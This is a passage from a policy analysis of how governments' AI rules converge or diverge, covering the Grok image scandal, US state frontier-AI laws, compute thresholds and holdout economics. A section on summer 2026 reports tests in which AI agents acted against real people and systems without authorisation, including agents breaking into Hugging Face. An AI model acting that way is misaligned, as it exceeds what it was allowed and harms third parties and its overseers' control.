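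These governments acted at about the same time but took different measures. Three blocked Grok. The EU, the UK, India, Canada and California opened or widened investigations. South Korea ordered X to introduce age verification and content filters, Australia demanded information about safeguards, and Brazil issued recommendations. France reported images for removal and referred the matter to its media regulator. The January summary lists eight of the G20's 19 member countries as having acted on Grok. Germany and Italy were covered by the EU's investigation, and since the summary gives only highlights, some of the rest may have acted too. It records no action by the US federal government.

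X responded by restricting edits to images of real people in places where such content is illegal, so people in countries without a suitable law may get less protection. The strictest measures were also short-lived. By mid-February, Asia AI Policy Monitor had reported that Indonesia had restored access to Grok.

### Where the lasting rules came from

Two binding rules on sexualised images took effect in the year of the Grok scandal, and both came through legislation that was already under way. The British parliament had passed its offence in 2025, and the government brought it into force in January 2026. EU lawmakers were already amending the AI Act when the scandal broke, and they added a ban to that bill. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). ChatGPT prompted a similar change in 2023, when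 lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models to the AI Act, which was still a proposal. A shock seems to change pending laws more easily than it creates new ones, so its lasting effect in a country depends partly on what the legislature is working on at the time.

Britain and the EU both have rules against non-consensual intimate images, but they use different legal instruments. The British offence applies to a person who makes an intimate image of an adult, or asks for one, without consent or a reasonable belief in consent. The EU rule forbids anyone to sell, deploy or use an AI system that generates such images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. Violations can bring the highest fines under the AI Act (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

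The EU ban has had little visible effect so far. A day after it began to apply, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). One day is too soon to judge enforcement, although the sites' operators had known the date for months. The Commission's investigation of X is a better test because it began in January under the Digital Services Act, an older law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The investigation still had no outcome in early December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok as a risk, and doubts that adding provisions is better than enforcing the existing ones.

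### After AI agents broke into outside systems

The events of summer 2026 came closer to what people usually mean by an AI emergency. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and the developers OpenAI and Anthropic each published accounts of tests in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) acted against real people and systems without authorisation. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute alone recorded 19 such events in ten test runs. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

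The next table sorts the main government responses by their legal weight.

| Type of response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Statement | EU invitation to frontier developers (16 September); joint call by 20 countries and the European Commission (21 September) |
| Voluntary or non-binding text | US accord with AI companies; China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 |
| Bill | Australia's AI Kill Switch and Data Centre Control Bill |
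| Action under existing law | California's lawsuit against OpenAI (November) |
| Binding rule scheduled beforehand | EU powers to enforce duties for general-purpose models (August) |

The table contains no new binding rule written in response to the break-ins. The *Global Digital Policy Roundup* highlights for August (Buza and Vaithyanathan, 2026) and September (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) don't include one either. This is partly because binding rules take time. The EU needed eleven months to get from the Grok scandal to a ban in force, even with a suitable bill already available. Some of the actions in the table would also have happened without the break-ins. The EU had fixed the date for its enforcement powers in 2024, and China had published the two earlier versions of its framework in September 2024 and September 2025.

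The clearest sign of alignment is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint call published by the office of Finland's president. It refers directly to AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". The signatories ask companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, a much more varied group than the countries that usually follow EU law.

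But the call is not binding, and a company's own protocol cannot make testing legally mandatory. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). By the definition that Schwab and colleagues use, frontier developers are based only in the United States and China, so no signatory had one. Not signing did not necessarily mean opposition, since Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that same week he wanted to broker a global agreement during the UK's coming presidency of the G20.

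The only response with immediate legal consequences came from California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The state's lawsuit alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026).

A milder version of this pattern had occurred in April 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Authorities in four jurisdictions responded within weeks, according to the newsletter techieray. The European Commission relied on cybersecurity duties that developers already had, British financial authorities issued a joint statement, Japan convened a task force, and South Korea set up a committee. None of these steps placed a new duty on developers.

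### Why some shocks align governments and others do not

Three conditions help explain why governments responded differently to Grok and the break-ins: visible harm, an existing legal power and an easy response. Anyone who used X could see the harm from Grok, and its victims were identifiable people in many countries. People learned of the break-ins mostly through technical reports, and the direct victims were a few companies.

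Legal powers differed even more. Privacy and online safety regulators could act against ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok without new legislation, but few authorities have comparable powers over the development of a model. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions and found that four in five of the bodies responsible for AI had mandates that predate general-purpose models. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models could act on what they found. Prohibitions in these jurisdictions covered uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as the systems' capabilities. Rules on use are better suited to a scandal over images than to a model that has shown a dangerous ability in a test.

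The responses to all three chatbots were also inexpensive, since a government spends little to open an investigation or remove an app from official phones. But governments also closed schools and workplaces almost simultaneously during the pandemic, even though this was enormously expensive. Sebhatu and colleagues quote the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, who suggested that each closure put pressure on other governments "under fear of being accused of negligence". If an AI accident killed many people, the political damage from doing nothing could likewise outweigh the economic cost of a strict rule. According to Schwab and colleagues' summary, the British research institute Chatham House expects meaningful global coordination on AI only after a cross-border crisis, and only where there are institutions to build on.

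These episodes are too few to tell how much each condition matters, especially since the Grok scandal met all three. They are also a biased sample, because they became well known partly because governments responded to them. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, added 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and the great majority led to no joint action by governments. Forecasts based on Grok alone will therefore greatly overestimate how much governments will coordinate after the next incident.

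## How similar are national AI rules in 2026?

Regulators were able to act against Grok quickly because they already had powers over online content and personal data. Rules written for AI itself are newer and harder to compare because governments have put them in laws, decrees, guidelines, purchasing terms and strategy papers. Digital Policy Alert, a database of government decisions on the digital economy, recorded more than 600 regulatory developments aimed at AI providers between January 2023 and June 2024 (Giardini and Fritz, *The Anatomy of AI Rules*, 2024). How similar national rules look depends largely on which of these documents a researcher counts, including whether they count non-binding ones.

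### National strategies agree on aims

Countries agree most closely in their national AI strategies, which set out what a government wants from AI and how it hopes to get it. Canada published the first in 2017. The number of countries with one rose from 49 at the end of 2020 to 95 at the end of 2025. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) coded the goals, methods and principles in 74 of them. Support for AI research appears in 71 and ethical use of AI in 68. The strategies differ much more on human rights goals, public involvement in decisions, and principles such as diversity and inclusion.

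Two of the 74 strategies drawn at random will both support research 92% of the time. This is of little use for prediction, because nearly every strategy supports research. Strategies also place no duties on companies. Faveri and Bhasin themselves warn of "ethics washing", in which governments adopt ethical language but do little to act on it.

They also compared countries' strategies with those of their regions. African countries' strategies were the closest to their regional strategy, although the African Union cannot make its members follow it. EU members' strategies matched the EU's on regulation and the economy but less on human-centred principles. The African result is weak evidence that the African Union influenced its members, since it adopted its strategy only in 2024, after several members had published theirs, and may have drawn on them.

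### Twenty jurisdictions, few binding duties

The best source on companies' duties is the mapping of individual provisions by Schwab and colleagues. In June and July 2026 they searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. They found 101 documents with 382 provisions relevant to general-purpose AI, in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibitions and the monitoring of incidents, and reporting serious incidents. Only 85 of the provisions (22%) are binding law in force, and just over half of those are in the EU (26) and Brazil (18).

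Even the binding provisions often cover different subjects. All 12 of Britain's are in two statutes on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. Brazil's come from criminal, judicial and electoral rules, while its general AI bill is still before the legislature. A model developer therefore has far less to do in either country than in the EU, although a count of binding provisions would make both look like close followers of the EU.

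Schwab and colleagues count ten jurisdictions with no binding provision, but companies still face binding rules in some of them. France and Germany are among the ten because they have written no binding rules of their own, although the EU's AI Act applies directly in both. The ten also appear to include the United Arab Emirates, where a financial free zone in Dubai has two binding provisions. The other seven are Japan, Israel, Switzerland, Kenya, Chile, Nigeria and South Africa.

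The gap between having provisions and having binding ones is widest for evaluation, meaning the testing of models and the checking of claims about them. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one evaluation provision, counting guidance and bills that have not passed, so the chance that two drawn at random both have one is 63%. But only 6 of the 136 evaluation provisions are binding, and only two of those bind the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's AI Basic Act. Counting France and Germany as bound by EU law, the chance that two jurisdictions both bind developers is 3%. The Korean case is doubtful, since Schwab and colleagues state elsewhere that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty of this kind.

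The EU and South Korea are also the only two of the twenty that use the amount of computing in a model's training to decide which models fall under special duties. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, although a developer may argue that its model carries no systemic risk. South Korea's decree sets a threshold of 10²⁶ and adds a state-of-the-art test and a severity test. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore face the EU's strictest duties but fall outside the Korean class.

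Definitions are no more alike. Of the 52 definitions of general-purpose AI or a related class in the twenty jurisdictions, more than two thirds leave out the ability to do many different tasks, which is what makes a model general-purpose. Many only list the kinds of content the system produces. *Artificial intelligence policy worldwide* (Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues, 2026) compared AI laws in eight jurisdictions, including China, Russia and the United States. Most of the broad AI laws place the heaviest duties on the riskiest systems, but they are inconsistent about which systems count as "high-risk".

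These counts have several weaknesses. Schwab and colleagues normally recorded one provision per section of a document, so a long code of practice counts for more than a short statute with severe penalties. They built their four areas partly from the EU's AI Act, which makes the EU's rules look more complete than a neutral list would. They also chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the 22% does not represent the world as a whole.

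A document's legal status can also be a poor guide to its effect. Japan has no binding provisions, but a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignored the central bank's guidance on AI would risk its licence. In Chile, many commercial chatbots began to identify themselves as AI after the consumer agency recommended it. Some binding rules, meanwhile, go unenforced. Hilliard and colleagues found that enforcement against AI companies has typically concerned data protection, intellectual property, discrimination and deception, which existing laws already covered.

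### The EU, China and the United States

The mapping leaves out the United States and China, where the frontier developers are based. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that governments' approaches to AI are best compared as whole portfolios of laws, guidance, institutions and funding, because looking only at the best-known document can hide gaps and strengths. This matters especially for the three largest powers, which rely on different kinds of documents.

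The EU relies on one law, the AI Act, for all its members, and differences inside the EU now lie mostly in how national authorities apply it. Two member states with the same duties on paper can still differ in how many staff their authority has and how readily it investigates. In *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, Schrepel (2026) mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and found that more than half of them apply the AI Act. Italy, for instance, adopted a decree in September 2026 to implement the Act's liability provisions, according to Buza and Yönt Gökcen.

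China has no general AI law. Its main AI rules are administrative measures, which agencies can issue without a legislative vote, and its internet regulator leads on most of them. They came one technology at a time, covering recommendation algorithms in 2022, synthetic media and generative AI services in 2023, and labels for AI-generated content in 2025. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must keep forbidden political content out of the answers. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register with the regulator. The generative AI rules exempt research and systems that the public cannot use. China's guidance on wider safety risks is not binding.

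The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law either. President Biden's 2023 executive order required frontier developers to report on training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Federal policy on testing has been voluntary since then, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers developments up to June 2026. After Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April 2026, the White House briefly considered mandatory review before release, but its June order only let companies offer the government early access to their models. The accord with AI companies that followed the summer's break-ins is also voluntary.

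The federal administration opposes strict rules on AI developers, but it has still imposed a severe and binding AI restriction. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. A comparison that covered only AI laws would miss this restriction.

A developer offering the same chatbot in all three places has to satisfy a Chinese regulator before launch, test its model and report to the EU's AI Office, and decide whether to give the US government early access. The Chinese rules are strictest about what the system may tell the public, while the EU's also cover rights, product safety and large-scale risks. All three powers have rules about AI, but knowing one power's rules would not help a company much in predicting another's.

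### The Council of Europe's convention

Binding international commitments did more than expert networks to align the strictness of environmental rules, so a treaty might do the same for AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened such a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024. Schwab and colleagues call it the only binding international treaty on AI. It takes effect once five signatories, including three members of the Council, have ratified it.

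The convention will probably do very little to make national rules equally strict. The environmental agreements that worked set specific limits, whereas the convention states general principles and requires governments to have some way of assessing risks and impacts. It lets each government choose how to apply those principles to private companies, and it excludes national security. Schwab and colleagues found nothing in it specific to the capabilities of general-purpose models, so the eight jurisdictions in their sample that negotiated or signed it took on no duties concerning those capabilities.

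Its membership is also uneven. Eleven countries from outside the Council took part in the negotiations. Five were Latin American, and the other six were rich OECD members. None came from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or continental East Asia. Cameroon and Ghana became observers in 2025, after the text was final.

### Copying among the American states

Copying is easier to see among the American states, because their laws are in one language and within one legal system. California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, became law in September 2025. New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, three months earlier, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) shows that the final New York text repeats much of California's word for word, including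 most of the legislative findings and the definitions of "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "foundation model". Both laws center on the same duties to publish a safety framework and follow it.

The next table compares the two laws with the EU's rules for the most capable models.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties apply from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
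| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations, or by designation |
| Developer's yearly revenue | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No minimum |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Independent evaluation | Optional, but companies must disclose whether they used it | As in California | In the voluntary code, with exceptions |
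| New protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Under an existing EU directive |

New York's law is about as close to a copy of California's as separate legislatures produce, yet its normal reporting deadline is 72 hours, a fifth as long as California's. Settings can differ even when one legislature has plainly used another's text. The difference is still minor for a company, which can meet both deadlines by always reporting within 72 hours.

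California's and the EU's compute thresholds differ enough to change which models the rules cover. As of May 2026, CSIS reported, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ operations and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The EU's strictest duties would cover all of these models, but California's would cover only the three above 10²⁶ (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, all from 2025), an overlap of about 17%. Newer models are probably missing from the list because companies seldom publish how much computing they use, so the true overlap is likely to be larger.

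Illinois went further than California and New York. Its law, SB 315, requires outside audits of frontier models, which legislators had cut from the other two states' bills before they became law. The audits are annual and begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Otherwise the law is similar to the other two, with incidents to be reported within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency. Democrats controlled all three state governments, which fits the pattern DellaVigna and Kim found for state laws since 2000, although three states are too few to confirm it.

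When New York followed California, it could not have learned from the results of California's law, which had not yet taken effect. Hochul gave no public explanation, but Phillips-Robins and Singer suggest that industry was less likely to fight the Californian version. CSIS gives a broader explanation, which it calls coevolution, in which the same few companies, experts and campaign groups worked on the state bills and the EU's code at the same time. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported an earlier Californian bill and then chaired a working group for the EU's code. The figure of 10²⁶ operations comes from Biden's order, which was also a benchmark for the EU's negotiators. If CSIS is right, much of the similarity has a common source, so it is weak evidence that California or Brussels can get others to follow.

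CSIS compared nine frameworks for frontier AI and found four measures in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, an assessment of risks and steps to reduce them. But it chose texts that address frontier AI, and some were not law. These included a bill that California's governor vetoed, bills still pending in Michigan and Massachusetts, voluntary commitments by companies and a proposal by Anthropic. The overlap is therefore evidence of what people who write frontier AI rules agree on, but little evidence of how many governments will adopt such rules. CSIS also points out that the bills that passed mostly resemble what leading companies already do. This makes the rules easier to agree on but limits how much they change company practice.

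Copying of this kind is unusual. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation* examined more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025 and found that repetition was common within a state but copying between states was rare. The copying between states mostly involved definitions, whereas New York copied both definitions and duties. Most state AI bills fail, and they cover everything from elections to hiring. Frontier AI laws may be different because they affect a handful of companies that operate in every state and want one set of duties.

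Official guidance to schools is another exception. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) compares the wording of state documents and finds passages in West Virginia's and Utah's guidance that also appear in a template from TeachAI, an education initiative. If both states copied them from the template, neither needed to influence the other. A ready-made text seems to spread more easily when no legislature has to vote on it and no company has much to lose.

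### Loosening can spread too

Governments removed capital controls in a wave, and the same could happen to AI restrictions. Some AI laws have already become more similar through weakening. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of death or injury. The changes that brought the bill into line with California's law removed this ban, narrowed the reporting duties and lowered the fines. Both states still ended up with stricter rules than they had without a law.

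Several other jurisdictions weakened or postponed AI rules around the same time. The next table leaves out proposals that simply ran out of time.

| Date | Jurisdiction | Change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | California | Governor vetoes SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models |
| January 2025 | United States | President revokes the executive order with federal reporting duties |
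| August 2025 | Colorado | Legislature postpones the state's law on high-risk AI from February to the end of June 2026 |
| October 2025 | California | New law postpones a duty to mark AI-generated content from January to August 2026 |
| December 2025 | New York | Governor and legislators agree to weaken the RAISE Act |
| January 2026 | South Korea | AI Basic Act takes effect, but the government promises at least a year without fines |
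| July 2026 | EU | Amendment postpones the duties for high-risk AI |

It is hard to tell how much these governments influenced each other. Colorado's legislators acted well before the EU's, so they cannot have been following the EU's decision, although the European Commission was already considering a pause that summer. California moved its marking duty to 2 August 2026, when the EU's transparency duties were due to begin, which is better evidence of coordination. Only New York's changes clearly followed another jurisdiction's text. Common causes may be enough to explain the rest, because the same companies lobby in all these places, and both Colorado and the EU struggled to get a complicated law ready on time.

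The federal government is also pressing the states directly, which is a form of coercion. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding, and limit that funding where the rules could make it less effective. An executive order that December set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A leaked draft of the order cited California's SB 53 as a burdensome law, but the published version did not mention it. Phillips-Robins and Singer think federal agencies probably lack the authority to override such laws on their own, so the main threat comes from Congress.

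In 2025 Congress rejected two attempts to bar state AI laws, one of which would have lasted ten years. In June 2026 House members of both parties proposed a framework that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A Senate draft would also override state laws, but it would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Companies would face fewer restrictions if Congress passed only the override, but passing the Senate draft's other provisions as well could give the United States a power over frontier models that the states have never had.

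An override would also distort the usual measures of similarity. If it cancelled every state's rule on some subject, all fifty states would match and agreement would reach 100%, so a researcher who reported only agreement could present mass repeal as perfect convergence. Overlap could not be calculated, because no state would have a rule.

Removing a rule where it began does not necessarily remove the copies. Biden's order was revoked almost two years ago, but its threshold of 10²⁶ operations remains in California and New York, and the same figure appears in South Korea's decree. Governments are also adding some restrictions while dropping or delaying others. Illinois passed its audit duty after New York had dropped a similar one, and the EU added new bans in the same amendment that delayed its high-risk duties. The duty to be able to shut down a model disappeared from American state bills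 after the veto in California, but legislators in Australia introduced an AI kill switch bill in September 2026. That month the European Commission also proposed new limits on AI companions for children. Buza and Yönt Gökcen report that providers would have to avoid designs likely to make children emotionally dependent, and that by default the systems could not store a child's earlier conversations for later use.

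### Four restrictions compared

Similarity also varies greatly by type of restriction. Labelling of AI-generated content is among the most widespread requirements. The EU, China and South Korea all have it, but they place the duties on different parties and require different marks. China requires both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's data. In the EU, providers must make AI output detectable by machines, and those who publish deepfakes must disclose them. California requires large providers to add a hidden mark and offer users a visible one.

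American proposals vary even more. *AI Watermarking* (2026) examines 43 laws and bills on watermarking: 32 from 18 states, ten from Congress and the EU's AI Act. Some deal with election advertising, others require marks on everything a model produces, and others make it a crime to remove a label. Seven became law, six of them in five states and the seventh in the EU. None of the federal bills passed. Most of the failed bills expired when the legislative session ended, so their failure is weak evidence that legislators opposed labels.

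Incident reporting is rarer. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped have no provision of their own on it, and only three of the 27 provisions they found state both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Two are the EU's, and the third, from Brazil, covers only the use of generative AI in the courts. South Korea has a general AI law, but its reporting provision comes from voluntary guidelines for financial companies, so it would not apply to an accident at a company outside finance.

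Most evaluation provisions let companies or agencies test their own systems. Schwab and colleagues found that 90 of the 136 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow or require an independent evaluator. The documents usually name a type of test but not the result that would count as a failure. Therefore, even if two countries both require safety testing, a model that one regulator considers unsafe could satisfy the other.

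Bans have more legal force. In the mapping, about half of the 90 bans on uses of AI are binding, compared with a fifth of the 24 bans on what a system can do. But governments often ban different things. Their provisions on losing control of an AI system, for example, vary in kind and detail. The Emirates have a general principle that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people, while New South Wales requires its agencies to complete an assessment that includes questions about shutdown and self-copying. Of the 127 prohibitions in the mapping, 56% also do not specify how to detect a breach.

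Even bans on the same harm can apply to different companies. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) compares the federal law and 63 state laws on AI-generated intimate images made without consent. Minnesota's law of May 2026 mainly targets "nudification" apps and leaves out the underlying models, while Tennessee's and Arkansas's laws cover the models too. A company that supplies only a model could therefore be liable in Arkansas but not in Minnesota, although both states would count as having banned the practice.

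The last table gives rough ratings of how similar the rules are at each level. The figures for twenty jurisdictions are from Schwab and colleagues, who included guidance and bills. For legal force, two jurisdictions count as similar only if both have binding rules, since otherwise two countries with only advice would match perfectly.

| | Presence | Instrument | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | High among the large powers, though the US has only state laws | Medium: visible labels, hidden marks or both | Medium: binding in the EU, China, South Korea and some US states, with very different penalties |
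| Incident reporting | Medium: 10 of 20 jurisdictions, plus three US states | Low: some create a channel for AI, others use existing ones for finance or cybersecurity | Low: few binding duties on developers outside the EU and the US states |
| Model evaluation | High: 16 of 20 | Medium: mostly self-assessment, but China requires a security assessment before launch | Very low: 6 of 136 provisions are binding |
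| Bans | High: 18 of 20, including duties to monitor incidents | Medium: mostly bans on uses, but of different uses | Medium: about half of the bans on uses are binding |

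## When do holdouts persist?

A holdout is a jurisdiction that has not adopted a restriction after most comparable jurisdictions have. Some holdouts have little effect on other countries, while others attract the activity that those countries have restricted. How long a holdout lasts depends mainly on what it gains by staying out, whether its refusal harms other countries, and whether those countries can do anything about it.

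### Incentives to follow and harm to others

Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, studied what happens after a dominant financial centre adopts a new rule. The dominant centre was usually the United States, whose market was so large that it could keep the rule even if no other country copied it. The outcome depends on whether other countries gain by copying the rule, and whether the dominant centre suffers if they don't.

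| | Others gain by copying | Others gain by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusal harms the dominant centre** | Markets spread the rule, and an international body gives technical help (bank capital) | The rule spreads only under political pressure, usually through an international body (money laundering) |
| **Refusal does it little harm** | Markets spread the rule, and governments have little to do (accounting standards) | The rule probably does not spread, and nobody presses for it |

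Accounting standards show how strong the market incentive can be. When the German carmaker Daimler-Benz restated its 1993 results under American rules, a profit of 615 million marks became a loss of 1.8 billion. European companies adopted those rules anyway because they wanted to sell shares in New York, so Washington did not need to press their governments.

Holdouts are hard to eliminate in money laundering, because a country with strict bank secrecy can win deposits from countries that give it up. The US Congress first tried to act alone. It told the Treasury to get foreign governments to make their banks record cash deposits over $10,000, and allowed the president to cut uncooperative banks off from the American payment system. Little came of this, partly because the Treasury opposed it and feared retaliation against American banks. Pressure on one haven can also move the money to another.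 Simmons sees this as the reason for working through a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which can press many countries at once.

This theory assumes one dominant centre, but AI has at least two. In an essay for Cato Unbound (2007), the political scientist Daniel Drezner argued that the governments with the largest markets, then the United States and the EU, set the rules that others follow. In his view, agreement among them is necessary and sufficient for effective global regulation, and they agree only if each expects the benefits of common rules to exceed the cost of adjusting its own laws and industries. China's market is now comparable, so China would have to agree too. "Sufficient" also seems too strong, since the large powers agreed on rules against money laundering and compliance was still patchy, including in their own countries.

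### Why the last holdout can have the most to gain

Simmons points out that the fewer countries offer lightly supervised banking, the better the terms they can demand. A simple model shows how quickly this incentive can grow. Ten identical countries are deciding whether to ban an activity that is worth 100 a year in total and moves freely to wherever it is legal. A ban is worth 2 to the country that passes it, because it prevents some local harm. Every country with a ban imposes a penalty p on every country without one. If k other countries already have the ban, then

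gain from staying out = 100 / (10 − k) − 2 − p × k

| Other countries with the ban | No penalty | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 0.5 | −13.5 |
| 3 | 12.3 | −2.7 | −23.7 |
| 7 | 31.3 | −3.7 | −52.7 |
| 8 | 48 | 8 | −48 |
| 9 | 98 | 53 | −10 |

Without penalties, a country always does better not to join, and the last holdout gains twelve times as much from staying out as it would if nobody had joined. A penalty of 5 creates a tipping point, with countries joining only once three others have the ban. The ban then spreads to eight countries and stops, because the last two share enough business to cover the penalties. A penalty of 12 brings in all ten, although the first to join still does so at a loss.

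The example exaggerates how much of the world's business a single small country could take in. It is also too optimistic about penalties, which harm the countries that impose them too. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warned that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that linking trade to a global problem creates at best a coordination game, in which countries want to do what they expect the others to do. They can therefore all stay out of an agreement as well as all join it.

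A country can also gain more by staying out even when no business moves. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) attributes this to larger coalitions making deeper emissions cuts. Each member of a climate agreement takes account of the damage its emissions do to the other members, so the agreed carbon price rises with each new member. A country that leaves avoids this price but keeps most of the benefit of the others' cuts. If all countries are identical, the equations imply that a member of a two-country agreement gets a benefit of 2 by staying and 1.5 by leaving. In a four-country agreement, the figures are 8 and 9.5, and in a ten-country agreement, they are 50 and 81.5. In this case, only agreements of two or three countries are stable.

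Small penalties could persuade holdouts to join an agreement. Nordhaus calculates that a fairly low tariff on all imports from non-members would persuade most countries to join a climate agreement, as long as the agreed carbon price was no more than about $50 a tonne.

### The arithmetic of unanimity

Holdouts are likely even if nobody gains by being one. If ten jurisdictions each have a 50% chance of adopting a restriction and decide independently, all ten will adopt it about once in a thousand times. Correlation raises that figure, and a beta-binomial model shows by how much. In this model, all ten jurisdictions have the same chance of adoption, but the chance itself varies. It might be high in a world where a serious accident has just happened and low in one where it hasn't. If p is the average chance and ρ the correlation between any two jurisdictions, the probability that all ten adopt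 is the product, for i from 0 to 9, of

(a + i) / (a + b + i), where a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ

| Average chance of adoption | Correlation | All ten adopt | None adopts | Some adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 17.6% | 17.6% | 64.8% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| 90% | 0 | 35% | under 0.1% | 65% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 74% | 1% | 25% |

A correlation of 0.5 is strong. If each country has a 50% chance of adopting a restriction, learning that one has adopted it raises the chance that another will to 75%. Among the 24 industrialised countries in the environmental data, the comparable correlation was never above about 0.33 at the start of any decade. Even at 0.5, the ten countries are almost twice as likely to split as to all make the same choice if the average chance of adoption is 50%. If each has a 90% chance, at least one still stays out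 about a quarter of the time.

The model probably overstates the chance of unanimous adoption when a restriction rewards holdouts. With an average adoption chance of 50% and a correlation of 0.5, it gives the tenth jurisdiction a 95% chance of adopting once the other nine have. But in the payoff example, the tenth country has the strongest reason to refuse. The model also treats all jurisdictions alike, so it can't distinguish a holdout by Iceland from one by the United States, a difference that matters a great deal.

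### How the ozone treaty drew countries in

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other ozone-depleting chemicals, which were once used in refrigerators and spray cans around the world. Manufacturers could have moved to a country outside the treaty, but the treaty barred members from trading in the chemicals with non-members. According to *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, this prevented companies from relocating to a non-member and still selling to members. In the payoff model, such a trade ban shrinks the 100 that holdouts compete for. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes the result as a tipping point, after which the remaining countries had little choice but to join.

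India at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol because it planned to expand its production of CFCs. It joined in 1992, after richer members had set up a fund to help poorer ones pay for the switch away from CFCs. By 2000 the treaty had 170 members (DeSombre 2000, *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*), and every member of the United Nations has since joined.

It is hard to say how much of this success came from the trade measures. Substitutes for CFCs were available, people easily understood the risk of skin cancer, and for some influential countries the benefits justified acting alone. Adjustment costs were therefore low for the countries whose markets mattered most. A limit on the most capable AI models would lack these advantages, though a serious accident might make the danger easy to understand.

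### Tax havens and the American exceptions

Bank secrecy survived decades of complaints from other countries' tax authorities. It began to collapse after the United States passed a law in 2010 that takes 30% of certain American payments to any foreign bank that doesn't report its American customers. Large banks needed American securities, so Switzerland and many other countries cooperated. More than 100 jurisdictions have since adopted an OECD standard under which tax authorities automatically send each other information on foreigners' accounts.

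The United States has not adopted that standard, and it gives other countries less information than it receives from them. Its threats helped create the system, but it is now the most important holdout. No other government has threatened American banks with a similar penalty.

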